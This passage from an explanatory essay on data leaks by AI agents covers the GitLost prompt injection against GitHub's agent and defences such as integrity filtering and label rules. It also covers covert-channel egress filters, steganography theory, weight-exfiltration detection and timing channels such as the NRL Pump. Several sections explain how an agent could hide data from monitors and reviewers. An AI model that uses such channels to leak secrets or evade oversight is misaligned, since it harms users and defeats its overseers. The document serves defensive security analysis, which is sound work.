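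Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on web applications in which a visitor types a database command into a form. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader who disagrees with the comparison. Programmers fixed SQL injection by separating the visitor's data from the database's commands, whereas an AI agent is supposed to act on what users write. The objection is reasonable for an agent that answers issues, because someone who opens an issue is asking for something and the agent has to work out which requests are proper. Preventing improper requests from reaching private data is easier than identifying them.

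### A flaw or a misconfiguration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek reported it as a security defect. Expert Insights put "misconfigured" in its headline and blamed a workflow with too many permissions, combined with a safeguard that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. Noma sells access controls for AI agents, so it has some incentive to favor the more alarming description.

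GitHub doesn't seem to have taken a public position. Noma told the company about the leak before publishing and suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when the story was published, and it did not respond to The Register, the news site that Levi told about the attack.

The argument for calling the leak a misconfiguration is that someone had to give the agent a token with wider access than the default. With the default token, the agent could not have read the private README. Even with the wider token, the workflow's author could have confined the agent to the current repository with one line of settings.

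A company might have good reasons to add the wider token. GitHub quotes a customer, the car retailer Carvana, in its announcement of the public preview, praising the product for changes "that span multiple repositories". Anyone who adds a token for such work has to remember to narrow its use, because the setting for permitted repositories defaults to everything the token can reach. Vijendra Malhotra, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, argues that private repositories were never a real security boundary and worked as one only while every reader was a human employee. He says a company that connects an agent to them should treat their contents as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

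Both descriptions are partly right, but the case for a design flaw seems stronger. Although the customer created the dangerous combination, GitHub's software had the information needed to detect it. The software had data showing which repository was private and that the comment would be public, but it didn't compare the two.

### Where a person could approve

SiliconANGLE points out that nobody approved the comment before it appeared. GitLost therefore tested automatic checks and provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. A reviewer might well have wondered why a reply to a stranger included a file from another project, but to recognize the leak, she would have needed to know or check that the other project was private.

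GitHub deliberately left out human approval, which its specification lists among the inadequate traditional defences because it creates bottlenecks. GitHub does offer a staged mode, in which the software simulates the agent's requests and summarises them without carrying them out. A reviewer could catch a leak in that preview, as long as strangers can't read it too, the way they can read a run's stored files on a public repository.

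On a public repository, the write job publishes a pull request before a developer decides whether to merge it. If Noma's workflow had been allowed to open pull requests and one had contained the private README, a developer who rejected it the next morning would have been too late to prevent the leak. To protect secrets, approval has to come before publication, and in this system software controls that step.

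A company can also require approval before the agent starts. In Noma's test, an automatic rule assigned the issue, but a company could ask an employee to confirm each assignment instead. This would usefully put a person between the stranger and the agent. However, the employee would be judging a plausible message, seemingly from a sales executive, before the agent had written the comment containing the private file.

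### Filtering what the agent reads

One way to break the trifecta is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. GitHub calls its version integrity filtering. GitHub's page on the feature ranks every issue, comment and code change by how far to trust it:

- *Merged* content has been accepted into the project's main branch.
- *Approved* content comes mostly from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. Everything in a private repository also counts as approved.
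- *Unapproved* content comes from outside contributors.
- The lowest ordinary level, *none*, includes people with no history in the project.

The gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below the minimum level before the agent can read it. The minimum is "approved" on public repositories unless the author chooses another, and private repositories have no filter by default.

Authors can lower the minimum to "none", name outsiders to trust, or let maintainers admit a particular issue by labeling it. Many will want to, because an agent that sorts public issues has to read issues from the public, and GitHub itself suggests "unapproved" for that work. GitHub warns authors who choose "none" not to apply the agent's output without review.

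Whether the default would have stopped GitLost depends on who opened the issue and how its text reached the agent. If the account that opened the issue belonged to a member of the organisation, the issue would have counted as approved. The filter works on what GitHub returns when the agent calls a tool, but older documentation from GitHub Next shows how to insert the triggering issue directly into the agent's instructions after the usual cleaning. As documented, the filter would not catch text inserted this way.

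Integrity filtering also doesn't prevent leaks that involve no attacker, since all the text in the exchange can be trustworthy. For example, if a trusted colleague asks a reasonable question on a public issue and the agent finds the best answer in a private repository, it may quote the private file in its public reply.

### Rules against private-to-public flows

To stop that kind of leak, the software has to keep track of where data came from. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how labels could do this, an approach that Microsoft's prototype FIDES also takes. Each private repository has a secrecy tag, and an agent must carry that tag before it can read from the repository. The agent may then write only to places that carry all of its tags:

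tags(agent) ⊆ tags(destination)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In Noma's test, the agent would have carried the private repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the condition would have failed and the software would have refused the comment.

A label rule would block the comment without reading it. It would block a quoted README, a paraphrase, a harmless thank-you, and a comment with a message hidden in its word order. This makes it stronger than any scanner, and it works equally well whether the leak comes from a mistake, an outsider's instruction or the model's own aims. The drawback is that an agent with access to private data could no longer answer the public at all.

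GitHub built the labels before it used them for secrecy. GitHub Next wrote in an undated article that the product tracked data from private repositories but did not yet block leaks, and that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The gateway did filter outputs, but according to an older version of GitHub's documentation, the compiler derived the filter's rules from the agent's read permissions. If the agent could read all repositories, the filter accepted all writes, and if it could read only certain repositories, the compiler added those to the filter's list of accepted labels. The rules were meant to let permitted work through, and rules built this way are unlikely to stop an agent from publishing what it was allowed to read.

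In *Under the hood*, GitHub had promised controls that would depend on whether a repository was public or private. Version 1.14.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* has no gateway settings for this, but GitHub added them in the next version. Their names suggest that they restrict the agent to reading public repositories and check whether an output will appear somewhere public.

The restriction is on by default, but workflow authors can opt out with a setting called *private-to-public-flows*. Setting it to "allow" lifts the restriction for the whole workflow, but the compiler rejects that value unless strict mode is off. Authors can also exempt particular tool servers, which strict mode permits. Authors should therefore now have to choose GitLost's combination of permissions deliberately, whereas before it took only a broad token and a default that nobody had narrowed.

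A rule that checks only whether a repository is public or private misses leaks between private repositories. A contractor may have access to one private repository but not another, and a comment that copies data from the second into the first would expose it to the contractor without making it public. The general label rule would stop that comment because each repository has its own tag.

The software can also label only data from sources it supports. GitHub Next explains that each new source, such as a company's bug tracker or chat system, needs its own component, called a guard, to attach the labels. A customer log that reaches the agent through a tool without a guard has no label to carry forward.

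Secrets could also leak through the agent's memory. Lampson wanted a confined program to forget everything between calls, but GitHub's agents can keep a cache from one run to the next. GitHub's specification divides the cache by integrity level, so that a run exposed to strangers can't plant text for a more trusted run to read. This division doesn't separate notes on private files from notes on public ones, although the cache's key does depend on which repositories the workflow may read.

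If the company's product were open source, the new rule would forbid the overnight billing fix, because the agent reads a private customer log and then proposes a change to public code. The company could keep the fix in a private repository until a developer had checked and published it. If it exempted the workflow instead, the label would no longer protect the log, and the company would have to rely on inspecting the text the agent writes.

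## A filter for agent messages: hidden content and what can be removed

A company that has to rely on inspecting the agent's text can automate some of the work. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a filter that sits between an AI agent and everyone it writes to. Many companies already scan messages for known secrets and keep lists of approved destinations. Neither measure would stop a message that looks ordinary and goes to an approved address but carries data in its spacing. Metere's filter can remove such data without detecting it first, by standardising the spacing of every message.

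Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent sends and when, and knows how the filter works, but doesn't control the filter or the computer it runs on. The filter is meant to make leaks too slow to be useful. Metere doesn't claim that it prevents them entirely, since an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

### How the filter works

Each stage of the filter can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. If a stage crashes while it is enforcing its rules, the filter cancels the message. Metere lists ten stages for text:

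| Stage | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Canonicaliser | Removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and puts fields in a standard order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks credentials and values marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much data encoded or random-looking passages could hold |
| Replay sentinel | Flags messages that repeat an earlier one with cosmetic changes |
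| Noise injector | Evens out runs of spaces and punctuation |
| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one standard form |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the whole message |
| Timing scrambler | Delays each message by a random amount |
| Behavioural invariants | Limit how much and how often the agent sends |
| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages alongside the real ones |

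The canonicaliser runs first so that the later stages receive standardised text. The scanners come before the stages that change the wording, because they measure what the agent tried to send. The semantic scrambler and the LLM scrambler are alternatives, so a company would run at most one.

When a company first installs the filter, only the canonicaliser and the taint tracker act on messages. The other stages only log what they would have done, because they could damage a table or a long piece of code. Metere regards the canonicaliser as lossless, assuming that the characters it removes have no legitimate use in an agent's messages. That is fair for English, but standard Persian spelling uses one of those characters.

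The filter also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which suspicious content uses up and which refills at a set rate. For example, a block of n symbols in base64, a 64-symbol code that programs often use to write data as text, can carry at most 6n bits. When the budget runs out, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination. Metere describes the scanner's estimates as deliberately too high. That may be true of passages that look encoded, but a choice between two ordinary sentences contains nothing unusual for the scanner to measure, so the filter probably wouldn't count it against the budget.

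The image filter rounds each pixel's red, green and blue values to one of 64 levels. This changes a value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 and destroys any data hidden in the two lowest bits. Metere acknowledges that an attacker could use the third-lowest bit instead. Rounding to 32 levels would destroy data there too, but the change might be just noticeable. The sound filter removes frequencies that humans can't hear and tones too faint to notice beside louder ones.

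Audible sound is harder to filter, because removing it would ruin speech and music. An attacker can turn data into audible tones (sonification), and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably tell the result from real audio. The filter therefore relies on *attestation*, a digital signature showing that an approved tool produced the file. When the system starts, it loads a fixed list of trusted signing keys and permitted kinds of media, such as charts or synthesised speech. Files of a permitted kind with a valid signature pass through unchanged, and the filter scrambles everything else.

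A signature shows which tool made a file, but not whether the file contains hidden data. A charting tool that works correctly would presumably sign a chart even if the agent had picked the chart's numbers to carry a message.

### Measuring what gets through

To test the filter, Metere used fifteen encoders, programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound. After the filter had processed each message, a matching decoder tried to recover the bits. Metere measured success as the mutual information between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

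I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. If the decoder always recovers the right bit and both values are equally common, the result is one bit. If the decoder's output is unrelated to the hidden bit, p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y) and the result is zero. Small samples tend to make the estimate too high, so Metere applied a standard correction.

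With every stage switched on, the decoders recovered nothing from any of the text channels. In the default setting, the canonicaliser blocked five of them: two kinds of invisible character, characters that reverse the direction of text, lookalike letters, and the order of fields. Spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 blocks still carried all their hidden data, although the filter flagged every message that used them. On average, the default setting reduced capacity by 60.2%. These figures come from 20 trials per channel. In a separate test with 40 trials per channel, the semantic scrambler reduced decoders to close to guessing for four kinds of hidden wording, with 51.6% of the bits right.

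The image and sound filters also brought the decoders close to 50%, with one exception. An agent that sends a series of images can encode data in the average brightness of each one. To stop this completely, the filter would have to give every image the same average brightness, which would make dark and bright charts equally grey. Instead, it rounds the average to one of eight levels. This limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, down from about 8, and using two levels limits it to one bit. An attacker who sent one bit per image still succeeded with either setting.

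The brightness result is in one respect a better guarantee than some of the zeros, although Metere presents it as the exception to them. Its three-bit limit follows from the number of brightness levels, so it holds however an attacker uses them. The result for invisible characters also holds for any attacker, because no decoder can read characters that the filter has removed. The zero for synonyms is weaker, because a test with one encoder and one decoder can prove that a channel is open but not that it is closed to everyone else. The scrambler knew the synonyms in the test, and another attacker could use different ones.

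Metere left the LLM scrambler, the stage that should remove the most hidden wording, out of these measurements because its output varies and it needs a live model. The sound filter defeated the few audible encodings that Metere tried, but the paper makes no general claim about sonification. The encoders were simple programs, whereas an AI agent might hide data in choices that nobody had listed. Metere works for Enclawed, whose software includes the filter, and tested it with encoders built for the same paper. An outside team might have tried attacks that the filter's designer had not considered.

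### Representation, wording and choice

A proposal can carry hidden data in how it is represented, how it is worded and what it proposes. Each of these needs a different remedy.

**Representation** covers characters, spacing and the order of fields. A form with ten fields has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order alone can hide 21 bits, even if it means nothing to the person reading the form. Converting each message to a canonical form removes all of this hidden capacity.

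**Wording** is the choice between ways of saying the same thing. In an old story, a postal censor who suspected a code changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back, "Is father dead or deceased?" Trusted software can likewise reword every message. If it produced the same output for all texts with the same meaning, wording would carry no information.

Real rewriting software falls short of that. Metere's semantic scrambler changes only the patterns its designer specified. A language model can change much more, but its output may still depend on how the agent phrased the original. The model may also follow instructions contained in the text. If the model is unavailable, Metere's filter sends the agent's wording unchanged.

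Metere's filter acts on messages as they leave. It should rewrite proposals before approval, so that the reviewer approves the final text. Code needs more care than prose, since a small change can break a program.

**Choice** is what the agent decides to propose. Suppose the agent could make either of two acceptable proposals, a and b, with different meanings. Let M(a) be the meaning of a, and let R(a) be the text that the rewriting software produces from it. If the software preserves meaning, then

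M(R(a)) = M(a) and M(R(b)) = M(b).

Since M(a) and M(b) differ, the two rewritten texts also have different meanings, so an observer who understands them can tell which proposal the agent chose. If the choice depended on a secret, the observer learns something about the secret. Software could prevent this only by replacing one proposal with the other, which would change the meaning.

In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues found that in every case they could measure, paraphrasing failed to remove data carried by a model's choice of what to do.

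The line between wording and choice depends on what the software has to preserve. If only a program's behaviour mattered, trusted software could move the calculation in the overnight billing fix back out of its helper function. But the way the code is organised may be part of what the agent is proposing. Even if only behaviour mattered, no complete canonical form could exist, because it could be used to decide whether any two programs behave identically, and computer scientists have proved that no program can do that in every case.

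### The prisoners and the warden

If a filter can't remove all hidden content, a company might hope to detect what remains. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described a similar situation as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden reads. The warden will punish them if he suspects a code, so they have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent. A read-only agent and the observer are in the prisoners' position, and the approval gate is in the warden's.

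In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons reports that the prisoners could hide data in part of the code that proves a message is authentic. The more of the code's r bits they use for this, the fewer remain to protect against forgery. Under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden data can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

The prisoners succeed if the warden can't tell messages with hidden content from innocent ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this idea a mathematical definition. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent messages, and P_S the distribution of messages that contain something hidden. Their relative entropy is

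D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

A hiding scheme is *ε-secure* if this quantity is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. Reading a message then gives the warden no information about whether it contains anything hidden.

Cachin's definition limits how well any detector can perform. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, he misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), which is about 93% for ε = 0.1. Over 100 independent messages, that minimum falls to 2^(−10), or roughly one in a thousand, so observing more messages may eventually let him catch an imperfect scheme, but not a perfect one (ε = 0).

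Cachin warned that the definition is only as good as its description of innocent messages. If innocent messages were random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

### When undetectable hiding is possible

Prisoners can manage without perfect security, as long as no warden with a realistic amount of computing power can tell messages with hidden content from ordinary ones. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that such hiding is possible if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. The 2009 journal version (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) also proves the converse, that undetectable hiding requires one-way functions.

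In their construction, the sender uses only messages that it might have sent anyway. The secret affects which ones it sends, but the choice looks random to anyone without the key. A warden could know exactly how the scheme works and how likely every innocent message is, and still be unable to detect its use.

The proof relies on several conditions. First, the sender needs some freedom about what to send. Hopper and colleagues measure this by min-entropy:

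H_∞ = −log₂(p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the most likely message. If there is only one message the sender could plausibly send, p_max is 1 and the min-entropy is zero, so there is nowhere to hide anything. If the most likely message has a probability of one half, the min-entropy is one bit. A general-purpose scheme that tries to hide more bits than the min-entropy becomes detectable.

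The sender must also be able to draw many samples of what it would normally say in the same situation. In a scheme that works with any kind of message, each extra bit hidden in a block of text roughly doubles the number of samples needed, so hiding 20 bits in a block would take about a million. Hopper and colleagues call this sampling the weakest point of their constructions. Their proofs assume perfect sampling, but a person asked to write the same letter many times might not produce independent versions. A language model is probably better suited to this, because software can run it on the same prompt as often as necessary.

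Finally, a receiver must be able to decode the message. In the basic scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret key. *Public-Key Steganography* shows that two parties who have never exchanged a secret can also hide messages from a warden, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Schroeder de Witt writes that AI agents may not need a shared key either, if their messages have enough entropy. In a prompt injection, the attacker can supply the encoding along with the instruction.

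Despite these results, a detector may catch an agent that hides data in a clumsy code, so detection may still be worth having. But it can't provide a guarantee, because a message may contain hidden data even when the detector finds nothing.

Hopper and colleagues also considered a warden who may change messages before passing them on. If he could replace each one with a fresh innocent message, he would destroy everything hidden in them. But if he must keep his changes within known limits, hidden data can survive as long as no single message is an allowed replacement for every message the sender might have sent. The proof for this case needs the stronger assumption that the sender and receiver can both reproduce the same samples.

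The maximum rate is about log₂(1/δ) bits per message, where δ is the largest share of innocent messages that one replacement could stand in for. If the warden must preserve meaning and the sender has four equally likely things to say, δ is one quarter and up to about two bits per message survive.

### Removing freedom instead of searching for messages

A sender hides a message in the choices it is free to make, so a defender can remove those choices without having to find the message. Sorting the fields of a form does this on a small scale by fixing their order. So does limiting an agent to a menu of proposals, which lets the company calculate how much information the agent's choice could carry. Metere designed the filter this way because some hidden messages are impossible to detect.

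Nearly all the freedom in how a language model's words are chosen can also be removed. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and separate software called a sampler uses a random number to pick one. An attacker who has taken over the server could replace the sampler with one that picks tokens to encode stolen data, and the text could still look normal.

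*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against this attack, aimed at theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The random numbers come from a recorded starting value called a seed, so the model, the input and the seed should determine every token. A separate trusted server recomputes a random selection of responses and checks whether the tokens match.

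They don't always match, even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one wins. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were open to this kind of variation. The checking software therefore accepts a set of tokens, A_t, at each position t. A response that passes can carry at most

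Σ log₂ |A_t| bits,

where |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. A position with only one acceptable token contributes nothing.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on several open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They assume that the checking server and the logs are secure, that the attacker can't predict which responses will be checked, and that no side channels, such as timing, exist.

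Harmless mismatches make it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one such mismatch in 41% to 87% of normal responses, depending on the model. Their method adds up evidence over many responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, as long as the prompts and the server software stay similar to those used for calibration. In simulations where the attacker didn't know the seed, it raised the alarm in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 responses.

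An attacker who knew the seed could make changes only where two tokens were nearly tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without setting off the alarm. At that rate, stealing a whole model would take a very long time, but leaking a 512-bit key would take only about 17,000 tokens, or roughly 60 responses of the average length in the tests.

Neither method helps if the model itself is the source of the leak. Rinberg and colleagues state that theirs provides no defence when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The trusted server runs the same model on the same input with the same seed, so it reproduces the leak and detects no mismatch. Even with the seed fixed, the agent's output can depend on a secret in its input. If a company's name in the customer log leads the agent to put the billing calculation in a helper function, the recomputed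 fix will contain the helper function too. The same happens if the agent follows an instruction that an outsider planted in a bug report, because the bug report is part of the input.

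## The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump: leaks through timing and through reading

Filters and recomputation deal with the content of an agent's messages. An observer can also learn from a message's arrival time and from the requests an agent sends while reading. Military engineers met both problems on links meant to carry data only from a less secret system (Low) to a more secret one (High). The Guards let messages travel upward without review. But a reliable link also needs acknowledgements, which are short replies confirming that each message arrived, and these travel from High to Low.

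*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the dilemma. If High sends no acknowledgements, Low can't tell when a message has been lost or High has crashed, and may delete data that nobody has read. If High does send them, a Trojan horse on High can leak secrets by varying how long it waits before each reply, while a partner program on Low times the replies. A reviewer who read the replies would find nothing wrong, because they all have the same content.

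They measured this channel by counting patterns. Let N(k) be the number of different sequences of waits that add up to exactly k units of time. The capacity is

C = lim log₂ N(k) / k bits per unit, as k grows.

If the shortest possible wait is one unit and High can wait any whole number of units, eight sequences of waits add up to four units, such as 4, 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. In general N(k) = 2^(k−1), so the capacity is one bit per shortest wait. If High can wait only one or two units, the capacity is still about 0.69 bits. With a shortest wait of 10 milliseconds, the unrestricted channel carries 100 bits a second, and Millen's 512-bit key would leak in about five seconds.

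### How the Pump works

The Pump is a trusted device between the two systems, with a buffer that holds n messages. It stores each message from Low in the buffer and sends Low an acknowledgement. It delivers the messages to High and collects High's acknowledgements, which it never passes on to Low. While the buffer has room, High's latest reply doesn't directly determine how long Low waits. Once the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until High takes one, so Low's wait depends on how quickly High takes messages, and the timing channel reopens.

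To keep the buffer from filling, the Pump slows Low down to High's usual pace. It averages High's last m acknowledgement times and adds a random delay to Low's acknowledgements, with a mean of

Ā = H̄ − O − q·s̄

Here H̄ is the moving average, O is the fixed time that any exchange takes, q is the probability that the buffer is full, and s̄ is the average extra wait when it is. On average, Low therefore waits about as long as High does. A shorter wait would let the buffer fill up, and a longer one would leave High idle. Without a Trojan horse, the matching barely reduces performance, since the Pump is designed for cases where High is the slower side.

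The Pump draws its delays from an exponential distribution, so short delays are common but there is no maximum. If there were a maximum, any longer wait would have to come from High, and the noise would no longer hide it. In practice, a real Pump has to cut off extremely long delays.

The moving average slows signalling, because a slow reply from High raises the average and so delays later replies too. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1/(nO) bits per unit of time, down from 1/O without the added delays, provided m is at least n. In the example above, a buffer of 50 messages would cut the leak from 100 bits a second to two, and leaking the key would take over four minutes. Capping the rate of acknowledgements could achieve the same reduction, but would also slow honest users.

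This bound is not fully proven. Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways of exploiting the Pump, and they relied partly on judgement for the one that works through the average itself, because a full analysis was too complicated. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, returned to the problem with a model of the Pump in certain situations. Moskowitz and Kang also simulated bursts of messages and busy periods at the receiver, and found that a standard queueing formula underestimated how large a buffer the system needs.

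The laboratory developed the idea into a working device, and *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck) reports about 60 units in use. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to networks, where it also had to share capacity fairly and withstand attempts to block other users.

### When reading is an output

An AI agent that reads from an outside source is in High's position. It has to send a request to receive anything. A website's server logs the address, a search company receives the query, and a database may record which rows the agent asked for and when. These requests don't pass through the approval gate, which covers only proposed changes.

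A read-only agent therefore has an unreviewed output whenever it can choose its requests after seeing a secret and someone not entitled to the secret can see those requests. For example, if an agent reads confidential takeover papers and then searches its own company's database for every contract with the target, an administrator who reads the database log may guess that a takeover is being considered.

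OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule to stop agents from putting stolen text in web addresses. The agent may automatically fetch only addresses already recorded by an independent web crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers searches in its Deep Research product. The mechanism shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request.

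An address invented to hold a password would fail this check, but the agent can still signal by choosing among public addresses, as it could with a list of permitted images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits within a session, but says limited leakage would remain. On a site with 16 recorded pages, 16 fetches could then leak at most log₂ 16!, or about 44 bits, instead of 64, and the agent would have no new pages left to fetch in that session.

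Search queries can leak secrets even when nobody is attacking. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between synthetic company documents and the public web. A second model tried to work out private facts from the web queries alone. In one example, an agent searches for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020, finds the figure, 15%, in a company document, and uses it in its next search. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the chain's online traffic grew 15%.

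When the agent was the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to solve the tasks raised this to 51.8%, partly because it learned to send more queries. Warning the untrained agent about leaks in its prompt lowered the rate only from 34.0% to 25.5%, and the effect of the warning varied widely between models. Gurung and colleagues then trained the agent with a penalty for queries that revealed private information. This cut leakage to 6.5%, and the agent solved nearly as many tasks as the one trained without the penalty.

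The 6.5% figure depends on the observer, though. On a sample of 100 tasks, the privacy-trained agent's measured leakage was 7.3% with the original observer and 14.3% when the stronger model Opus 4.7 did both the guessing and the marking. The training removed many obvious clues, such as the company's name, but it puts no upper limit on what a better observer could infer.

### What the choice of page reveals

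An agent can also give away its task without putting any private information in a request. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs a website and gets a link to it placed on a page the agent visits. The site offers references on different subjects, and the agent opens the one most relevant to its work. From a series of these choices, the attacker can narrow down what the user asked.

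They estimated the capacity of six signals in an agent's web requests:

| Signal | Maximum capacity in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 |
| Which of k pages the agent opens | log₂ k |
| How many requests it makes, out of k possible counts | log₂ k |
| The order in which it opens m pages | log₂ m! |
| When it makes a request, in b distinguishable intervals | log₂ b |
| How much it downloads, in b distinguishable sizes | log₂ b |

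The choice of page was the most reliable. With four options, the attacker identified the right one in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal, compared with 58.6% for timing. Across 500 questions, the full attack recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 of 0.89. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if the attacker misses correct concepts or adds wrong ones.

Four existing defences, including Microsoft's label-based FIDES, lowered the scores by at most 0.03. Liang and colleagues had to adapt the defences to their tests, which may have weakened them. Still, the result makes sense, because the defences check for sensitive text, forbidden data flows or actions that don't fit the task, and opening a relevant reference is part of the task. A strict label rule would block every outside request once the agent had seen private data, which would prevent most of its research.

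Liang and colleagues propose making the requests depend less on the agent's interests. Software downloads every reference linked from a page, and the agent chooses among the local copies. If the agent needs another page, the software fetches it in a batch with randomly chosen pages, in random order. This reduced the attacker's average F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 and multiplied the number of pages fetched by 4.3. The attacker still recovered 91% of the correct concepts, but mixed with many wrong ones. In a separate test on one agent, guessing from the general subject alone scored only 0.13, so the requests probably still revealed something.

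### Reading without asking

To close the channel completely, a company has to make its outside requests the same whatever the secrets are. It can do this by keeping **local copies** of the sources an agent needs, such as software manuals or a list of public bug reports. If trusted software refreshes the copies every Sunday at midnight, the website's owner sees the same requests whether or not the agent has read about a takeover. The copies take up storage, and a weekly copy can be seven days out of date.

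The company could instead run a fixed set of queries every night and let the agent use whichever answers it needs. Letting the agent pick one query from a list of 32 would require less computation but could let it leak up to five bits per query.

For less predictable work, a component that has seen no secrets can fetch the material. It might start from a public bug report, collect relevant web pages, and pass them to the agent that reads the customer log. The agent must not be able to ask the component for more, because what it chose to request would then reach the outside. This approach works badly if the log shows that the fault is in a library nobody had thought to look up.

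A source can also push its data to the agent. A public bug tracker could send every new report to a queue inside the company, and the agent could read from the queue without contacting the tracker. If the tracker needs delivery confirmations, a Pump can send them and limit what their timing reveals.

### When a proposal arrives

Kang and Moskowitz set aside messages from High to Low, the direction an agent's proposals take. Suppose an agent submits one proposal an hour, and an observer can see when it arrives but can't read it. Since the proposal could arrive in any of 3,600 seconds, its timing can carry up to log₂ 3600 ≈ 11.8 bits. At that rate, the agent could leak a 512-bit key in less than two days.

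A company can remove this choice by having trusted software hold the proposals and release them on the hour. The observer then learns only whether there was a proposal, which is at most one bit if the agent never submits more than one. Proposals that arrive at random times wait half an hour on average and an hour at most. The software must keep to the schedule even when the agent is late, or the delay becomes a new signal.

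To remove the last bit, the software can release a fixed-size batch every hour and fill empty places with null entries, which contain no proposal.

| Release rule | Most information from timing | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At any second | 11.8 bits an hour | None |
| Hourly, if there is a proposal | 1 bit an hour | 30 minutes on average, 1 hour at most |
| Hourly, in a padded batch of fixed size | 0 bits | The same, plus an hour for each full batch that a proposal has to wait for |

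If the batch holds one proposal and the agent writes three in an hour, the third goes out two hours after the first. A larger batch shortens the queue, but the reviewer's software then has more null entries to discard. The size can't grow with the backlog, because the observer would see the change. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a similar trade-off in older systems, where many covert channels came from the way resources were shared between levels of secrecy. Other ways of sharing would have avoided those channels but been somewhat less efficient.

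Padding works only if the observer can't tell a null entry from a real one. A company can encrypt the entries and make them the same length, which protects against someone watching network traffic. On a public project, anyone can open an entry and see that it is empty, which reveals the bit that the padding was meant to hide. Anyone who can see the merged code also learns whether a change was merged.

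Random delays are a less demanding alternative, but they only reduce the leak. Metere recommends them for everyday use and notes that closing a timing channel requires a fixed release schedule. If software delays each proposal by a random time of up to ten minutes, an observer can still distinguish submission times that are at least ten minutes apart. An hour has room for six such times, so an agent can leak at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits by choosing among them.

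Human review has a similar effect. An observer who sees only the merged change can't easily tell when the agent submitted it, because the reviewer may have been asleep or busy. This lowers the rate of any leak, often by a lot. But people keep fairly regular hours, and an agent can influence how long a review takes by writing a longer or more difficult proposal. The observer can also average repeated signals. If review times vary by about two hours, averaging 16 independent repetitions reduces the uncertainty to about half an hour. Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump's delays to meet a limit, but nobody has done that for a reviewer's delays, so the company can't calculate a maximum leak from them.

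### Predictive mitigation

A padded schedule wastes effort if the agent is usually idle, but an unpadded one can leak one bit every hour indefinitely. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a compromise that limits the total leak over time. A mitigator between a program and its observers delays the program's outputs to fit a predicted schedule. It doesn't need to know how the program works.

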